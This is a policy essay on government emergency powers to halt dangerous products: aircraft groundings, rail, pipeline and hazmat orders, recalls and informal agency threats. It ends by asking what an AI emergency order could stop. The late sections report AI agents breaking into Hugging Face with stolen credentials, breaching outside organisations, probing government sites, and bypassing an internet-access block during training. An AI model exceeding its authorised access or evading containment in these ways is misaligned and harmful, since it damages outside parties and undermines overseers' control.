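On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor gave a wrong reading of the angle at which the wings met the air. The aircraft's new software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), relied on one such sensor at a time, and it repeatedly pushed the nose down to prevent a stall that was not happening.

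On 7 November, nine days after the crash, the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive. It gave airlines three days to add instructions to the flight manual on how to recognise the problem and switch off the motor that was moving the tail. The directive did not name MCAS or restrict flights. To issue it, the FAA had to find an unsafe condition that was likely to exist in other aircraft of the design. Section 39.5 requires nothing more, so the same finding could have supported a grounding.

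In early December FAA staff estimated that if nobody corrected the software, the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its life, with more than 2,900 deaths. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. The House Transportation Committee made the estimate public a year later.

Most of the projected crashes lay decades ahead, so the number is a weaker reason for an immediate grounding than it seems. If, as a rough illustration, 4,800 aircraft each flew for 30 years, they would fly 144,000 aircraft-years in total, and 15 crashes would mean one every 9,600 aircraft-years. About 350 aircraft flying for four months would add up to roughly 117 aircraft-years, with about a one in 80 chance of a crash and an expected loss of around two lives.

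Under pesticide law, an official would use the smaller figure, because that law considers only the risk from use during the ordinary procedure. The sliding scale from the lead-additive case might still favour grounding, since a one-in-80 chance of killing everyone on an airliner is very high by the standards of commercial aviation. Neither test would have helped if the estimate was wrong. The staff had one accident from which to assume how often the sensor would fail and how well pilots would respond.

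On 10 March 2019, 123 days after the directive, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed minutes after leaving Addis Ababa and killed 157 people. According to Ethiopia's preliminary report, the pilots cut power to the tail motor, as the procedure required, but could not move the tail by hand at that speed, and the power came back on shortly before the final dive. A second crash so soon suggests that the FAA had overestimated how much a change in the manual would help, though a crash could have happened even if the estimate of one in 80 was accurate.

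China grounded the aircraft on 11 March and the European Union on 12 March, while the FAA maintained that its data gave no basis for a grounding. The agency changed its position on 13 March, about 85 hours after the crash, when refined satellite tracking and evidence from the wreckage pointed to similarities with the Lion Air flight. It issued an emergency order under section 46105(c) that barred the aircraft from US airspace and barred US airlines from flying it anywhere.

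The order suited the evidence better than a directive would have. The FAA did not yet know why the Ethiopian aircraft had crashed, and it gave the possibility of a shared cause as its reason for acting. A possibility can more easily support an official's opinion that an emergency exists, which an order requires, than a finding that an unsafe condition exists, which a directive requires. The grounding lasted 20 months, until the FAA approved new software and pilot training in November 2020, and no court tested the order.

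Either trigger would have allowed the FAA to ground the aircraft after the first crash. The weakness was that neither provision governs the choice of remedy. A law could require an agency that finds a serious danger but chooses a milder measure to explain why that measure is enough and to give its own estimate of the harm that would remain. In December 2018, such a law would have required the FAA to compare its projection with the effect it expected from a few pages in a manual.

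### The 737-9 and the MD-11

The FAA acted much faster in January 2024. On the evening of 5 January, a panel that filled an unused doorway blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9 shortly after the aircraft left Portland, Oregon. The aircraft landed with no deaths. On 6 January, less than 20 hours after the blowout, the FAA issued an emergency directive that grounded 737-9s with the same panel until their operators had inspected them. The directive covered about 171 aircraft worldwide.

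| Event | FAA action | Time from event to action | Effect on flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air 737 MAX crash, 29 October 2018 (189 deaths) | Emergency directive, 7 November | 9 days | None; new instructions for pilots |
| Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crash, 10 March 2019 (157 deaths) | Emergency order, 13 March | About 85 hours | Grounded for 20 months |
| Alaska Airlines 737-9 panel, 5 January 2024 (no deaths) | Emergency directive, 6 January | Less than 20 hours | Grounded for about three weeks |
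| UPS MD-11 crash, 4 November 2025 (15 deaths) | Emergency directive, by 8 November | Less than four days | Grounded until inspected and repaired by an approved method |

The FAA did not know in January 2024 why the panel had come off. The NTSB reported a month later that the four bolts meant to hold it appeared to be missing when the aircraft left Boeing's factory. Missing bolts are a manufacturing fault, so the approved design might have been sound. But the panels were fitted in the same factory, so it was reasonable to think that others might be loose. During inspections, United and Alaska soon found loose parts on some of their other aircraft.

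Several things made the decision easier than in 2019. Mechanics could see and check the panel, so it was clear what would end the grounding. The fleet was smaller, and Alaska had already stopped flying its own 737-9s that night. The FAA had also been criticized for years for waiting to ground the MAX. The record does not show how much each factor mattered, but the ease of inspection probably mattered a great deal, because an agency can issue an order more easily when it can say what would end it.

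On 4 November 2025, the left engine of a UPS MD-11 cargo aircraft and the pylon attaching it to the wing tore away during take-off from Louisville, Kentucky. The aircraft crashed into an industrial area, killing its three crew and 12 people on the ground, one of whom died weeks later. UPS and FedEx stopped flying their MD-11s on Boeing's advice before the FAA acted. The FAA then issued an emergency directive that made the voluntary halt binding, the same step that mine inspectors took with Eastern Associated Coal. On 14 November, the FAA extended the grounding to the older DC-10 family because of its similar design.

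On 25 May 1979 an American Airlines DC-10 lost its left engine and pylon on take-off from Chicago, and 273 people died. The FAA first ordered inspections. In a suit brought by a passengers' group, a federal judge told the agency on 5 June to ground the aircraft. The next day the FAA suspended the design's certificate after finding more cracks. The grounding lasted until 13 July. Investigators traced the crash to damage from a maintenance shortcut that was used on several aircraft but not called for by the approved design.

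The 1979 grounding also tested the FAA's authority over foreign aircraft. The agency kept foreign DC-10s out of US airspace even after their home governments had declared them safe, and foreign airlines sued. In 1981 the D.C. Circuit held that the FAA had violated US treaty obligations to respect other governments' certificates. This limit mattered little in March 2019, because most foreign regulators had already grounded the MAX, but it could matter more for a regulator that acts first.

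Regulators may also leave the trigger unused when an early warning looks minor. In January 2026 the NTSB reported that Boeing had told MD-11 operators in 2011 about four failures of a bearing part in the same engine mount, on three aircraft. Boeing had concluded that the failures would not endanger a flight and recommended inspections. The FAA had not issued a directive to make the inspections compulsory. Section 39.5 would have allowed one if the agency had judged the condition unsafe, but for 14 years the agency had only Boeing's assessment that the condition was not unsafe.

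## What do rail and pipeline agencies do after a disaster?

The FAA can ground every aircraft of one design because they are all built to the same plan. Railroads and pipelines vary much more, but companies can still share a dangerous practice, and the Department of Transportation can order a whole industry to stop it. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) uses this power over trains, and the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA) uses similar powers over pipelines and the shipping of dangerous goods.

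### What the transport triggers require

Section 20104 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code lets the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) issue emergency orders when an unsafe condition or practice "causes an emergency situation involving a hazard of death" or injury. In 2008 Congress added significant environmental harm as a ground for these orders. Congress has not defined "emergency situation" for this power, but a separate provision that lets officials waive railroad rules defines it as a disaster such as a hurricane or a terrorist attack. If that definition also governed section 20104, the FRA could rarely act before a disaster.

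The hazardous-materials power in section 5121(d) covers goods that travel by road, rail, air or water. To use it, the Secretary of Transportation must determine that a violation or unsafe condition "constitutes or is causing an imminent hazard". The U.S. Code defines that hazard as a "substantial likelihood" that death, serious illness, severe injury or a substantial endangerment "may occur before the reasonably foreseeable completion date of a formal proceeding" to reduce the risk. Pesticide law also measures imminence by the length of a proceeding, but the transport wording is looser in one respect because it combines "substantial likelihood" with "may". Read literally, it could cover a death that is only possible, though a court would probably require the death itself to be substantially likely.

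Until 2005 the Department of Transportation needed a court order to stop a dangerous shipment. PHMSA's *Pipeline Safety* (2019) explains that a judge could rarely act before the journey was over. Congress then let the department issue emergency orders itself, and let its inspectors take a single package out of transport on a reasonable, documented belief that it "may pose" an imminent hazard. Orders with wider reach require stronger evidence, so an emergency order that can bind every shipper requires a determination rather than a belief.

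Pipeline law has two emergency powers. A corrective action order under section 60112 covers a pipeline whose operation "is or would be hazardous to life, property, or the environment" (OpenJurist, *Pipeline facilities hazardous to life and property*). The company normally gets a hearing first, but the Secretary can skip it if delay "will result in likely serious harm" (Counsel Stack, *Pipeline facilities hazardous to life and property*). In 2016 Congress added industry-wide emergency orders, now in section 60117(p), and copied the definition of imminent hazard from the hazardous-materials law.

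| | Rail order | Hazardous-materials order | Corrective action order | Pipeline emergency order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger required | An emergency situation with a hazard of death, injury or significant environmental harm | An imminent hazard | Operation that is or would be hazardous; likely serious harm from delay if there is no hearing first | An imminent hazard |
| Usual target | One railroad or all of them | Shippers, carriers or packaging makers | One pipeline company | Many pipeline companies |
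| If the agency's review runs late | The order lapses 30 days after issue | The order lapses 30 days after a petition | No automatic lapse | The order lapses 30 days after a petition |

Where an order can lapse, the Secretary can keep it in force by finding in writing that the danger continues. The rail deadline gives the agency less time because it runs from the date of the order. If a railroad petitioned on day 28, the FRA would have two days to complete a formal review, so it would almost certainly have to make the written finding to keep the order in force.

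### Lac-Mégantic and Emergency Order 28

Early on 6 July 2013 a train of 72 tank cars full of crude oil rolled into the town of Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and derailed. The fires and explosions killed 47 people. The only crew member had parked the train for the night on a slope about seven miles away, with too few hand brakes set to hold it. After he left, firefighters put out a fire on the lead locomotive and shut down its engine. The air brakes then slowly lost pressure.

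Canada's transport department issued an emergency directive on 23 July. The FRA followed on 2 August with Emergency Order 28 for US railroads. Federal rules had let crews leave a train unattended if they set a "sufficient" number of hand brakes. Under the order, railroads could not leave a train unattended on a main line outside a yard if it carried large amounts of certain dangerous cargo, unless a written plan justified it. Crews had to secure the locomotive cab and tell the dispatcher how many hand brakes they had set. A qualified railroad worker had to inspect any parked train that emergency responders had been on.

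The FRA acted about a year before Canadian investigators published their report. Locking a cab and checking the brakes made sense whatever else had gone wrong, so the agency did not need to wait for a full explanation. On harder questions, such as crew size, it only gave advice. In August 2015 the FRA put most of the order's requirements into a permanent rule. The NRC took far longer to do the same with its reactor security orders.

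The order was preventive for US railroads, because no American town had suffered a disaster like Lac-Mégantic. Other rail orders followed accidents in the United States. In 2008 the FRA restricted train crews' use of mobile phones after a collision in Chatsworth, California, killed 25 people. In December 2013 it issued an order to the Metro-North commuter railroad five days after a derailment in New York killed four. In 2021 Emergency Order 32 instead responded to the COVID-19 pandemic by requiring masks in railroad operations. If the numbering is complete, the FRA had issued 32 such orders in about fifty years. The railroad enforcement policy republished by CustomsMobile, a site that reproduces federal law, places an emergency order at the top of a range of remedies that starts with a warning.

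### Crude oil by rail

The oil at Lac-Mégantic came from the Bakken field in North Dakota, and trains carried large amounts of the same oil across the United States. In December 2013 an oil train hit a derailed grain car near Casselton, North Dakota, and burned for more than a day. Officials had been testing oil on its way to the railroads and found that shippers had put 11 of 18 samples in the wrong danger category.

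On 25 February 2014 the Department of Transportation used the hazardous-materials power to require shippers to test crude oil before sending it by rail. The order, based partly on evidence from tests, also barred them from classifying the oil in the least dangerous category of flammable liquid. A mislabelled tank car may travel safely for years, but firefighters and carriers rely on the label when something goes wrong.

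The department issued its second order on 7 May, a week after an oil train derailed and caught fire in Lynchburg, Virginia. The order required railroads to tell each state's emergency response commission about trains carrying at least a million gallons of Bakken oil, including their routes and how many to expect each week. It was meant to help local fire services prepare for a derailment, but could do little to prevent one because it did not slow the trains or require stronger tank cars.

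Congress put the emergency order's notice requirement into law. A statutory note on CustomsMobile requires the largest railroads to give states advance notice of trains carrying large amounts of flammable liquid, and defines that notice by reference to the order. The note also requires the railroads to give emergency responders electronic details of the cargo. This second requirement took much longer to put into effect, and in April 2025 PHMSA gave the largest railroads another year to comply with its rule on real-time cargo information.

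### A phone banned from aircraft

In 2016 the department used the same hazardous-materials power against a consumer product, Samsung's Galaxy Note 7 phone, whose batteries were overheating and catching fire. On 8 September the FAA advised passengers not to switch the phones on or charge them aboard aircraft. The Consumer Product Safety Commission announced a recall with Samsung a week later, but some replacement phones also overheated. On 5 October one began smoking in the cabin of a Southwest Airlines plane in Louisville, Kentucky, and everyone left the aircraft before take-off.

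The Commission widened the recall to 1.9 million phones on 13 October. The next day the Department of Transportation announced an emergency order that banned the phone from aircraft, whether in a pocket, in a bag or as cargo. The order could cover the phone because transport law treats lithium batteries as hazardous material. A PHMSA guide lists emergency orders among the powers the 2005 law gave the department.

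A recall stops sales and offers owners a refund, but it doesn't require them to return their phones. The transport ban bound passengers directly, though it applied only to air travel, so an owner could legally keep charging the phone at home.

By then Samsung had received 96 American reports of overheating, or about one for every 20,000 phones. The chance that any one phone would catch fire on a given flight was very small, and no aircraft had crashed. But passengers took many of the phones on flights each day, and a cabin fire at altitude could kill everyone on board. The department gave more weight to the severity of the harm than its definition seems to call for, since "substantial likelihood" literally describes only probability.

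### East Palestine: orders to clean up and advice to railroads

On 3 February 2023 a Norfolk Southern train derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, after a wheel bearing overheated. Eleven of the derailed tank cars held hazardous materials, and officials burned off the vinyl chloride in five of them because they feared an explosion. Trackside detectors had measured the bearing at 38°F above the air temperature, then 103°F, then 253°F. Norfolk Southern's rules called for a stop only at 170°F or more above the air temperature, and no federal rule set that threshold.

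| Agency | Response | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| EPA, 21 February | Ordered Norfolk Southern to clean up the contamination and pay the costs, under section 106 of the Superfund law | Binding |
| EPA, October | Ordered more work on polluted creeks, under the Clean Water Act | Binding |
| FRA | Advised railroads to review their bearing alarm temperatures and to watch for rising trends | None |
| PHMSA | Advised tank-car owners to consider replacing aluminium covers that can melt in a fire | None |
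| National Transportation Safety Board | Investigated and made recommendations | None; it cannot order railroads to change |

The binding orders dealt with the damage from one train, while the agencies that could have ordered other railroads to change their practices only gave advice. The wording of the FRA's emergency standard did not clearly prevent an order, since the agency could have called the high alarm temperatures an unsafe practice, as it did with leaving trains unattended in 2013.

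The difference is most likely that the FRA did not know exactly what to order. A railroad can set its alarm too high or too low, and a low setting stops many sound trains, some of them in awkward places. Locking a cab has no such drawback. The agency could have set a temporary limit while it studied the question, or required an inspection whenever a bearing warmed sharply between two detectors. A bad limit would have caused delays but might also have caught a failing bearing, so advice was easier but probably not the safest choice.

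### The pipeline power that nobody seems to have used

Until 2016, PHMSA had no emergency power to address a danger shared by many pipeline companies. Its 2019 rule on that power gave three examples of when the agency might use it: a natural disaster damages many pipelines in a region, an accident shows that a common practice is unsafe, or somebody discovers a serious flaw in a type of pipe or equipment, even if no accident has occurred.

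Congress put conditions on this power. Under the U.S. Code, the Secretary must consider, as appropriate, how the order would affect public safety, the economy, national security and the continuity of service to customers. The Secretary must also explain in the order how it fits the hazard and why the agency's weaker powers would not be enough. Industry groups asked for further limits, and PHMSA agreed to repeat in its rule that an order may go only as far as "necessary to abate the imminent hazard".

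The procedure is also demanding for the agency. Under eCFR's *Pipeline Safety Enforcement and Regulatory Procedures*, if a company asks for a formal hearing, an administrative law judge must report within 25 days, and PHMSA must prove its case by a preponderance of the evidence, as the NRC's staff must at a full hearing. Pipeline & Gas Journal (2016) warned that once PHMSA found in writing that the danger continued, an order could stay in place until the agency decided the petition, "however long that takes". The final rules let the company go to court once PHMSA makes that finding, but the order stays in force during the case.

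If an order lasts more than 365 days, PHMSA must assess whether the hazard still exists, then either lift the order or begin writing an ordinary rule. The reactor orders of 2002 and most interim final rules had no such limit.

When the first version of the rules came out, Transportation Secretary Anthony Foxx said in a U.S. Department of Transportation statement, "We hope we never have to use it". PHMSA had not issued an emergency order by the time of the 2019 rule, according to *PHMSA Updates its Latest Enforcement Tool*, a commentary by the law firm Bracewell. PHMSA's *Orders Issued*, an online summary with data to May 2026, lists six kinds of enforcement order or decision, and emergency orders are not among them. The summary might leave them out, but no pipeline emergency order is known.

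In September 2018, a gas accident in Lawrence, Massachusetts, closely resembled PHMSA's own example of an unsafe practice. Workers replacing an old gas main disconnected a pipe whose pressure sensors still controlled the new system. The sensors registered falling pressure, so the equipment pushed far too much gas into nearby homes. The fires and explosions killed one person and damaged 131 buildings. PHMSA could have ordered other gas companies that were replacing old mains to check their sensors first, but it issued no emergency order.

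Corrective action orders are much more common. They usually follow an accident, a spill or another immediate concern, according to PHMSA's *Summary of Enforcement Case Status*, which counts seven in 2002. In 2026 PHMSA issued one to Delfin Offshore Pipeline after a pipeline failed in Louisiana on 3 February.

As of August 2026, the emergency-order procedures had not changed since 2019, but related changes mostly favoured pipeline companies. In January 2026 PHMSA began letting companies postpone compliance work if they could prove that the work would worsen the "national energy emergency" President Trump had declared (Anchondo, 2026, *Pipeline companies can defer required work, feds say*). In April the agency added a way for companies to get a binding answer on a disputed point of law. An agency that lets companies defer routine safety work to protect the energy supply seems less likely to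 halt part of that supply in an emergency, especially since the 2016 law requires it to consider the economy.

### Can these powers prevent the first accident?

Pipeline law lets PHMSA act on harm that has not yet happened. Section 60112 covers a pipeline that "would be" hazardous, and the imminent hazard definition covers harm that may occur before the end of a proceeding, even one that has not begun. That period can be longer for a whole industry than for one company. An enforcement case against one pipeline operator might take months, but changing an industry's practice usually requires a rule, and the FRA needed two years to replace Emergency Order 28 with one. The 2019 pipeline rule refers to a formal proceeding "whatever its form", so PHMSA could argue that rulemaking counts. Companies would answer that ordinary notice and comment is an informal procedure, and no court appears to have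 settled the point.

Nearly all the orders described here followed an accident or a fire, though it did not have to be the disaster the agency feared or happen in the United States. A phone that smoked on the ground was enough for an agency to ban that model from flights, and American rules for parking trains changed after a derailment in Canada. Tests of crude oil also supported one order, although several trains had already burned.

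One provision in the pipeline rules makes it easier to act before an accident. If PHMSA determines that a type of equipment, material or technique is hazardous, it can treat any pipeline that uses it as hazardous unless the operator shows otherwise. If a laboratory found a brittle weld in one company's pipe, other operators using the same type of pipe could therefore have to prove that theirs was safe. Capability-based hazards in AI pose a similar problem. However, PHMSA still has to proceed against each operator separately, and it would need to know which pipelines contain the weld.

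Railroad workers or their representative can sue to compel an emergency order before an accident happens. They can do so if the workers may be exposed to imminent physical injury because the Secretary of Transportation has failed to issue an order "without any reasonable basis". Workplace safety law gives endangered workers a similar right. No suit is known to have forced a railroad order. The railroad provision covers only railroad employees, so people living beside the track in East Palestine could not have used it.

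## Do emergency powers change behaviour when they are not used?

PHMSA has apparently never issued a pipeline emergency order, and the EPA went almost 38 years between emergency suspensions of pesticides. Companies may be fixing dangers because they know an order could follow, or they may have little to fear from an agency that never acts. Orders would be rare in either case, so their number can't show whether the powers change behaviour.

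Suppose the owner of the factory tank could drain it and mend the weld in three days, losing $600,000 of production. If the agency issued an emergency order, the tank would stay empty until a hearing six weeks later, at a cost of $8.4 million. An owner who put the chance of an order at one in ten would expect to lose $840,000 by waiting, so he would mend the weld. At one in a hundred, he would expect to lose only $84,000 and would probably carry on. The agency's power could therefore get the tank repaired without being used, provided the owner thought an order was likely enough.

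### Food recalls and the power to order them

Food law offers something close to a test of this question, because the FDA had to rely on voluntary recalls of most foods until Congress let it order them in 2011. To order a recall, the agency must find a reasonable probability that a food is adulterated or mislabelled and will cause serious illness or death. The FDA used this power twice in the first seven years, according to Food Safety News' *FDA chasing after voluntary recalls but doesn't often take mandatory route* (2018).

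The recall procedure partly explains a low number of recall orders. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, explained in 2012 that an agency generally has to offer a company the chance to recall a product voluntarily before ordering a recall. Orders therefore reach only the companies that refuse.

Officials who hold such powers tend to think they work. Canada's food inspectors had ordered only seven recalls, but they told American auditors that the power was effective "because it is there", according to CIDRAP's *GAO looks abroad for food-safety oversight lessons*. In the FDA's *Strategic Coordinated Oversight of Recall Execution (SCORE)*, an agency official describes how staff remind reluctant companies what the FDA could do if they do not act. These are the opinions of people with an interest in keeping the power, and none of the countries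 the auditors visited had thoroughly evaluated its food safety system.

An audit by the health department's Inspector General (HHS OIG) supports the sceptic. It found that after the FDA gained the power to order food recalls, people were still at risk for several weeks after the agency knew that a food might be dangerous. The auditors attributed this to the agency's procedures, which set no deadlines for staff to request a recall or for companies to begin one. As in Flint, a legal power did little good while officials were slow to raise it.

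The FDA did act when a company refused outright. On 30 March 2018, during a salmonella outbreak, it asked Triangle Pharmanaturals of Las Vegas to recall products containing kratom, a plant with opioid-like effects, within 24 hours. The company did nothing, and the FDA ordered the recall four days after its request. The Feedstuffs commentary *Mandatory vs. voluntary recalls and FSMA* calls even that too slow. It also mentions two other cases in which the FDA began the process, and these may be the two uses that Food Safety News counted.

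No known study compares how quickly companies recalled products before and after an agency gained the power to order recalls. *Mandatory Food Recalls*, by Thomsen, Ollinger and colleagues, supports the idea of an effect with an economic model in which recalls can be worthwhile purely because the prospect of one makes companies invest in safety. The nearest measurements come from environmental regulation, where Short and Toffel found in 2010 that companies were more likely to keep voluntary commitments when regulators enforced the law seriously. If the same holds for emergency powers, companies respond to an agency's record of using its powers as well as to the statute.

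### Peloton: 18 days from a warning to a recall

On 17 April 2021 the Consumer Product Safety Commission told people with small children or pets to stop immediately using Peloton's Tread+, a treadmill that could pull a child under its rear roller. The Commission knew of 39 incidents, including a child's death that Peloton had announced less than a month earlier, and had found that public health and safety required a quick warning, according to CPSC (2021).

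The Commission had urged Peloton to recall the Tread+, according to Consumer Reports' *Urgent Safety Warning Issued for Peloton Tread+ Treadmill*, but the company resisted. Peloton said in a statement carried by Fortune (2021) that the treadmill met the applicable safety standards and that owners should follow the instructions to keep children away. Owners could not claim a refund because the Commission had issued only a warning.

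Consumer Reports removed the treadmill from its ratings on 21 April. On 5 May, Peloton stopped selling the Tread+ and agreed to a recall with full refunds. By then more than 70 incidents were known, according to Consumer Federation of America's *Peloton Recalls Tread+ Treadmill After Child's Death and Over 70 Incidents* (2021). The publicity had probably prompted some owners to report older accidents.

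Peloton recalled its treadmills without an order, which fits the view that emergency powers change behaviour even when they are not used. But in 2021 the Commission had not brought a known imminent-hazard suit for more than 30 years, and its own hearings can take years, so the legal threat was distant while the bad publicity was immediate. *The Effects of the News Media on a Firm's Voluntary Product Recalls* (Astvansh, Wang and Wei, 2022) found that news coverage, especially negative coverage, influenced companies' voluntary recalls of seriously dangerous products, but found no such effect on recalls that companies were forced to make. The Commission had also used one of its powers by issuing a public warning, so the case is better evidence for the effect of warnings than for the effect of an unused power to sue.

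### Threats as a substitute for rules

An agency can also press companies informally. In *Agency Threats* (2011), Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia, defends the use of warning letters, speeches and private meetings in which officials tell companies to change course or face action. He thinks such threats suit fast-changing industries, where a rule might write a bad guess into law for years and doing nothing would leave the public without a say. Threats are quick to make and, in his view, usually easy to withdraw. They also have a built-in check, because an agency has to turn to formal procedure if a company ignores its threat.

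That check is weaker when the agency has an emergency power. Wu was writing about threats that an agency could not enforce by themselves. If the agency could also issue emergency orders, a company that ignored a threat could receive a binding order that night and a hearing weeks later. The threat would be more effective because ignoring it would be riskier.

Brito (2014), in *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law*, objects to agency threats because an agency that lacks facts can investigate or hold public workshops, and can use the good cause exception if it cannot wait. Threats are meant to change what companies do, so a mistaken threat causes losses, and no court reviews it.

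He illustrates this with Buckyballs, a desk toy made of small, powerful magnets. Some children swallowed the magnets and needed surgery. In July 2012 the Consumer Product Safety Commission asked the makers and importers of such toys to stop selling them and recall those already sold. Eleven agreed. Maxfield & Oberton, which made Buckyballs, had two weeks to propose a plan. It submitted one on the afternoon of the deadline, and the Commission filed a formal complaint the next morning. Commission staff had meanwhile contacted the company's main retailers and suggested they take the toys off their shelves. Amazon and others did, and the company closed in December, before anyone had ruled on whether Buckyballs were unsafe.

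Much of this account comes from Craig Zucker, the company's co-founder. Brito also plays down the danger by citing the 22 injuries in the Commission's complaint, about one for every 100,000 sets sold, but agencies rarely hear of every injury. His point about procedure, that Maxfield & Oberton had a right to a hearing but its retailers had no reason to wait for one, doesn't depend on those figures.

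Threats can also replace law for too long. Cortez (2014), in *Regulating Disruptive Innovation*, shows that the FDA relied on informal threats when computers first entered medical devices, and that these became outdated over 25 years of enormous change in computing. He prefers the Federal Communications Commission's (FCC's) approach to the internet, which began with threats and soon moved to binding rules. However, Brito points out that courts repeatedly held that the FCC had no authority for such rules. An agency can therefore succeed with a threat where a rule would fail in court.

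Outsiders seldom see officials threaten companies. *Ruling by bullying* (Álvarez Ugarte, 2026) surveys research on industries from banking to Swedish textiles and finds consistent evidence that threats change companies' behaviour. It also analyses contacts in 2021 between US officials and social media companies, as a federal judge described them in a lawsuit over content moderation. Of the 92 events, 67 were emails, calls or meetings. The judge's account is disputed, and the companies may not be typical, but such records are very rare because companies have little reason to sue a regulator they must deal with again. The Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that officials may persuade companies to restrict other people's speech but may not coerce them. That rule is hard to enforce if nobody else sees the conversation.

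The number of formal orders an agency issues is a poor measure of how much pressure it applies. An agency that issued none in a decade might have been inactive, or it might have got the changes it wanted by phoning companies.

### The request to limit GPT-5.6

The US government got OpenAI to limit a model release in June 2026 without issuing an order. On 26 June, two weeks after the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners. The White House had asked it to, and a source told CNN that both sides considered the new model "on par" with Anthropic's Mythos (Gold, 2026, *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*).

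OpenAI CEO Sam Altman told staff that the government would approve access to GPT 5.6 "customer by customer". The company had discussed the limited release with two White House offices. Commerce Secretary Lutnick then called Altman and warned him not to go ahead without approval from more agencies, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, which cites The Information. Officials had not yet set up the voluntary review process that the June executive order called for.

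Altman did not object to the extra safety testing. "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers," he wrote, as quoted in TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*. OpenAI expected a wider release within weeks and said the arrangement should not become the long-term default.

OpenAI's agreement is the closest example in AI of an unused power affecting behaviour. Lutnick had just shown that he could take a rival's models offline in an evening, and OpenAI had good reason to think he could do it again. OpenAI may also have agreed because cooperation seemed the fastest route to a full release, so fear of a letter is a likely but unproven cause.

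The episode also supports the critics. OpenAI had no order to challenge, and a hospital or foreign company that the government turned down had nobody to appeal to.

A statutory stop power would not necessarily end such requests. The FRONTIER Act's "exclusive means" clause limits how officials may restrict a model, but an official could argue that a company that agrees to a request has restricted itself. The Act would still change the bargaining, because if the Secretary had to find a risk of a disaster on the scale the bill describes, a developer whose model posed no such risk could refuse with some confidence. No developer can refuse safely under a trigger as loose as "unacceptable risk".

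### Companies that paused themselves

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. On 18 August the company announced a two-week pause in some of the training it uses to prepare its latest models for release. It also delayed its largest planned training run of that kind until 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. In a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company said it had halted outside hacking evaluations and paused riskier training environments for several weeks.

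On 20 September, just over three weeks after OpenAI restarted its large run, an agent in training bypassed a block on internet access and asked an outside chatbot questions. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped that run and said it would also pause other work in which its most capable models use tools. The Associated Press linked this wider pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed government websites. At the end of the month, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

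These decisions weaken the claim that developers will never stop without an order. The shelved release is the strongest example, since OpenAI apparently gave up a product because of test results before the public had used it. Some of the pauses also affected training and internal testing, which the June letter did not cover.

It is much harder to say why the companies paused. Lutnick could still have sent another letter, the FRONTIER Act was before Congress, and the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the industry. But President Trump had publicly rejected AI guardrails by mid-September, and OpenAI paused again anyway. Companies also have their own reasons to stop when agents attack outsiders, including lawsuits and lost customer trust. The pauses are therefore weak evidence that a background power changes companies' behaviour, and decent evidence that other factors sometimes do.

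They also have limits as a substitute for an order. Each company decided how much to stop, for how long, and what evidence it needed to restart. OpenAI's September incident suggests that its August fixes were not enough. A regulator might have missed the same weakness, but it would not have been judging its own product.

Competition also affects a company's decision to pause. In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and it no longer expected to pause without a significant lead over competitors, according to Semafor. An order halting every developer would remove that reason to continue development, but an order against one company would not.

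The most important missing case is a developer that refuses to pause. A stop power is meant for companies that refuse to act voluntarily, like Triangle Pharmanaturals, but the developers that paused in 2026 did so willingly. Their conduct is weak evidence of how a less cautious company would behave, or of how they themselves would behave if a pause threatened their survival.

### The White House accord

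On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. On the same day he promised never to "stifle" AI.

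Wu's argument does not fit an agreement like this very well, because a threat works only if companies believe that something worse will follow. The companies may still keep their promises, since auditors can embarrass them and the signatories are watching one another. On 7 October, eight days after the signing, it was too early to tell whether they would.

The makers of all-terrain vehicles also negotiated their terms, but the government could enforce those terms in court. If a signatory of the accord dismissed its auditor, the government would have nothing to enforce. It could complain in public or look for another law to use, as it did with export controls in June.

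## What would an AI emergency order act on?

The companies that voluntarily paused work in 2026 stopped different things, including training runs, a release and outside tests. A law on emergency orders must specify which of these an official can stop. The choice was easier for the drafters of older safety laws, because each law lets an agency act on something clearly defined, such as a batch of goods, a pesticide registration, a factory, part of a mine, a reactor licence or an aircraft design.

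Officials can find these things and identify who controls them. Stopping them also usually leaves a safe state, in which the danger doesn't grow while the two sides argue. For example, a grounded aircraft can't crash. There are exceptions, since a reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown, and diabetics taking phenformin needed time to change treatment. Such exceptions are more common with AI.

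| What the order stops | Does stopping it leave a safe state? | Nearest older power |
|---|---|---|
| A training run | Mostly; the developer can resume from a saved copy | Air pollution order halting one plant |
| Stored weights | There is nothing to stop; safety depends on keeping thieves out | Security orders to reactors after September 2001 |
| Public access | Misuse through the service ends, but customers lose the service | Emergency suspension of a pesticide |
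| One capability | Only while the block holds | Suspension of a pesticide for certain uses |
| Use inside the company | Usually, unless the model helps to run safety systems | Nuclear order to one licence holder |
| Certain accounts | Until the same people open new ones | Removing one package from transport |
| Computing power | Everything on those chips stops, but copies elsewhere keep running | Mine order clearing one area |

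A training run is among the easiest things to stop. Developers save copies of a model as it trains, and no customer depends on an unfinished one. If a run used $1 million of computing a day, a 45-day halt would waste at most $45 million, and less if the developer gave the chips other work. But a halt doesn't undo what a model has already done outside the company. Anadolu reports that OpenAI's models used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face in July. Those credentials would have stayed exposed even if the models had been switched off.

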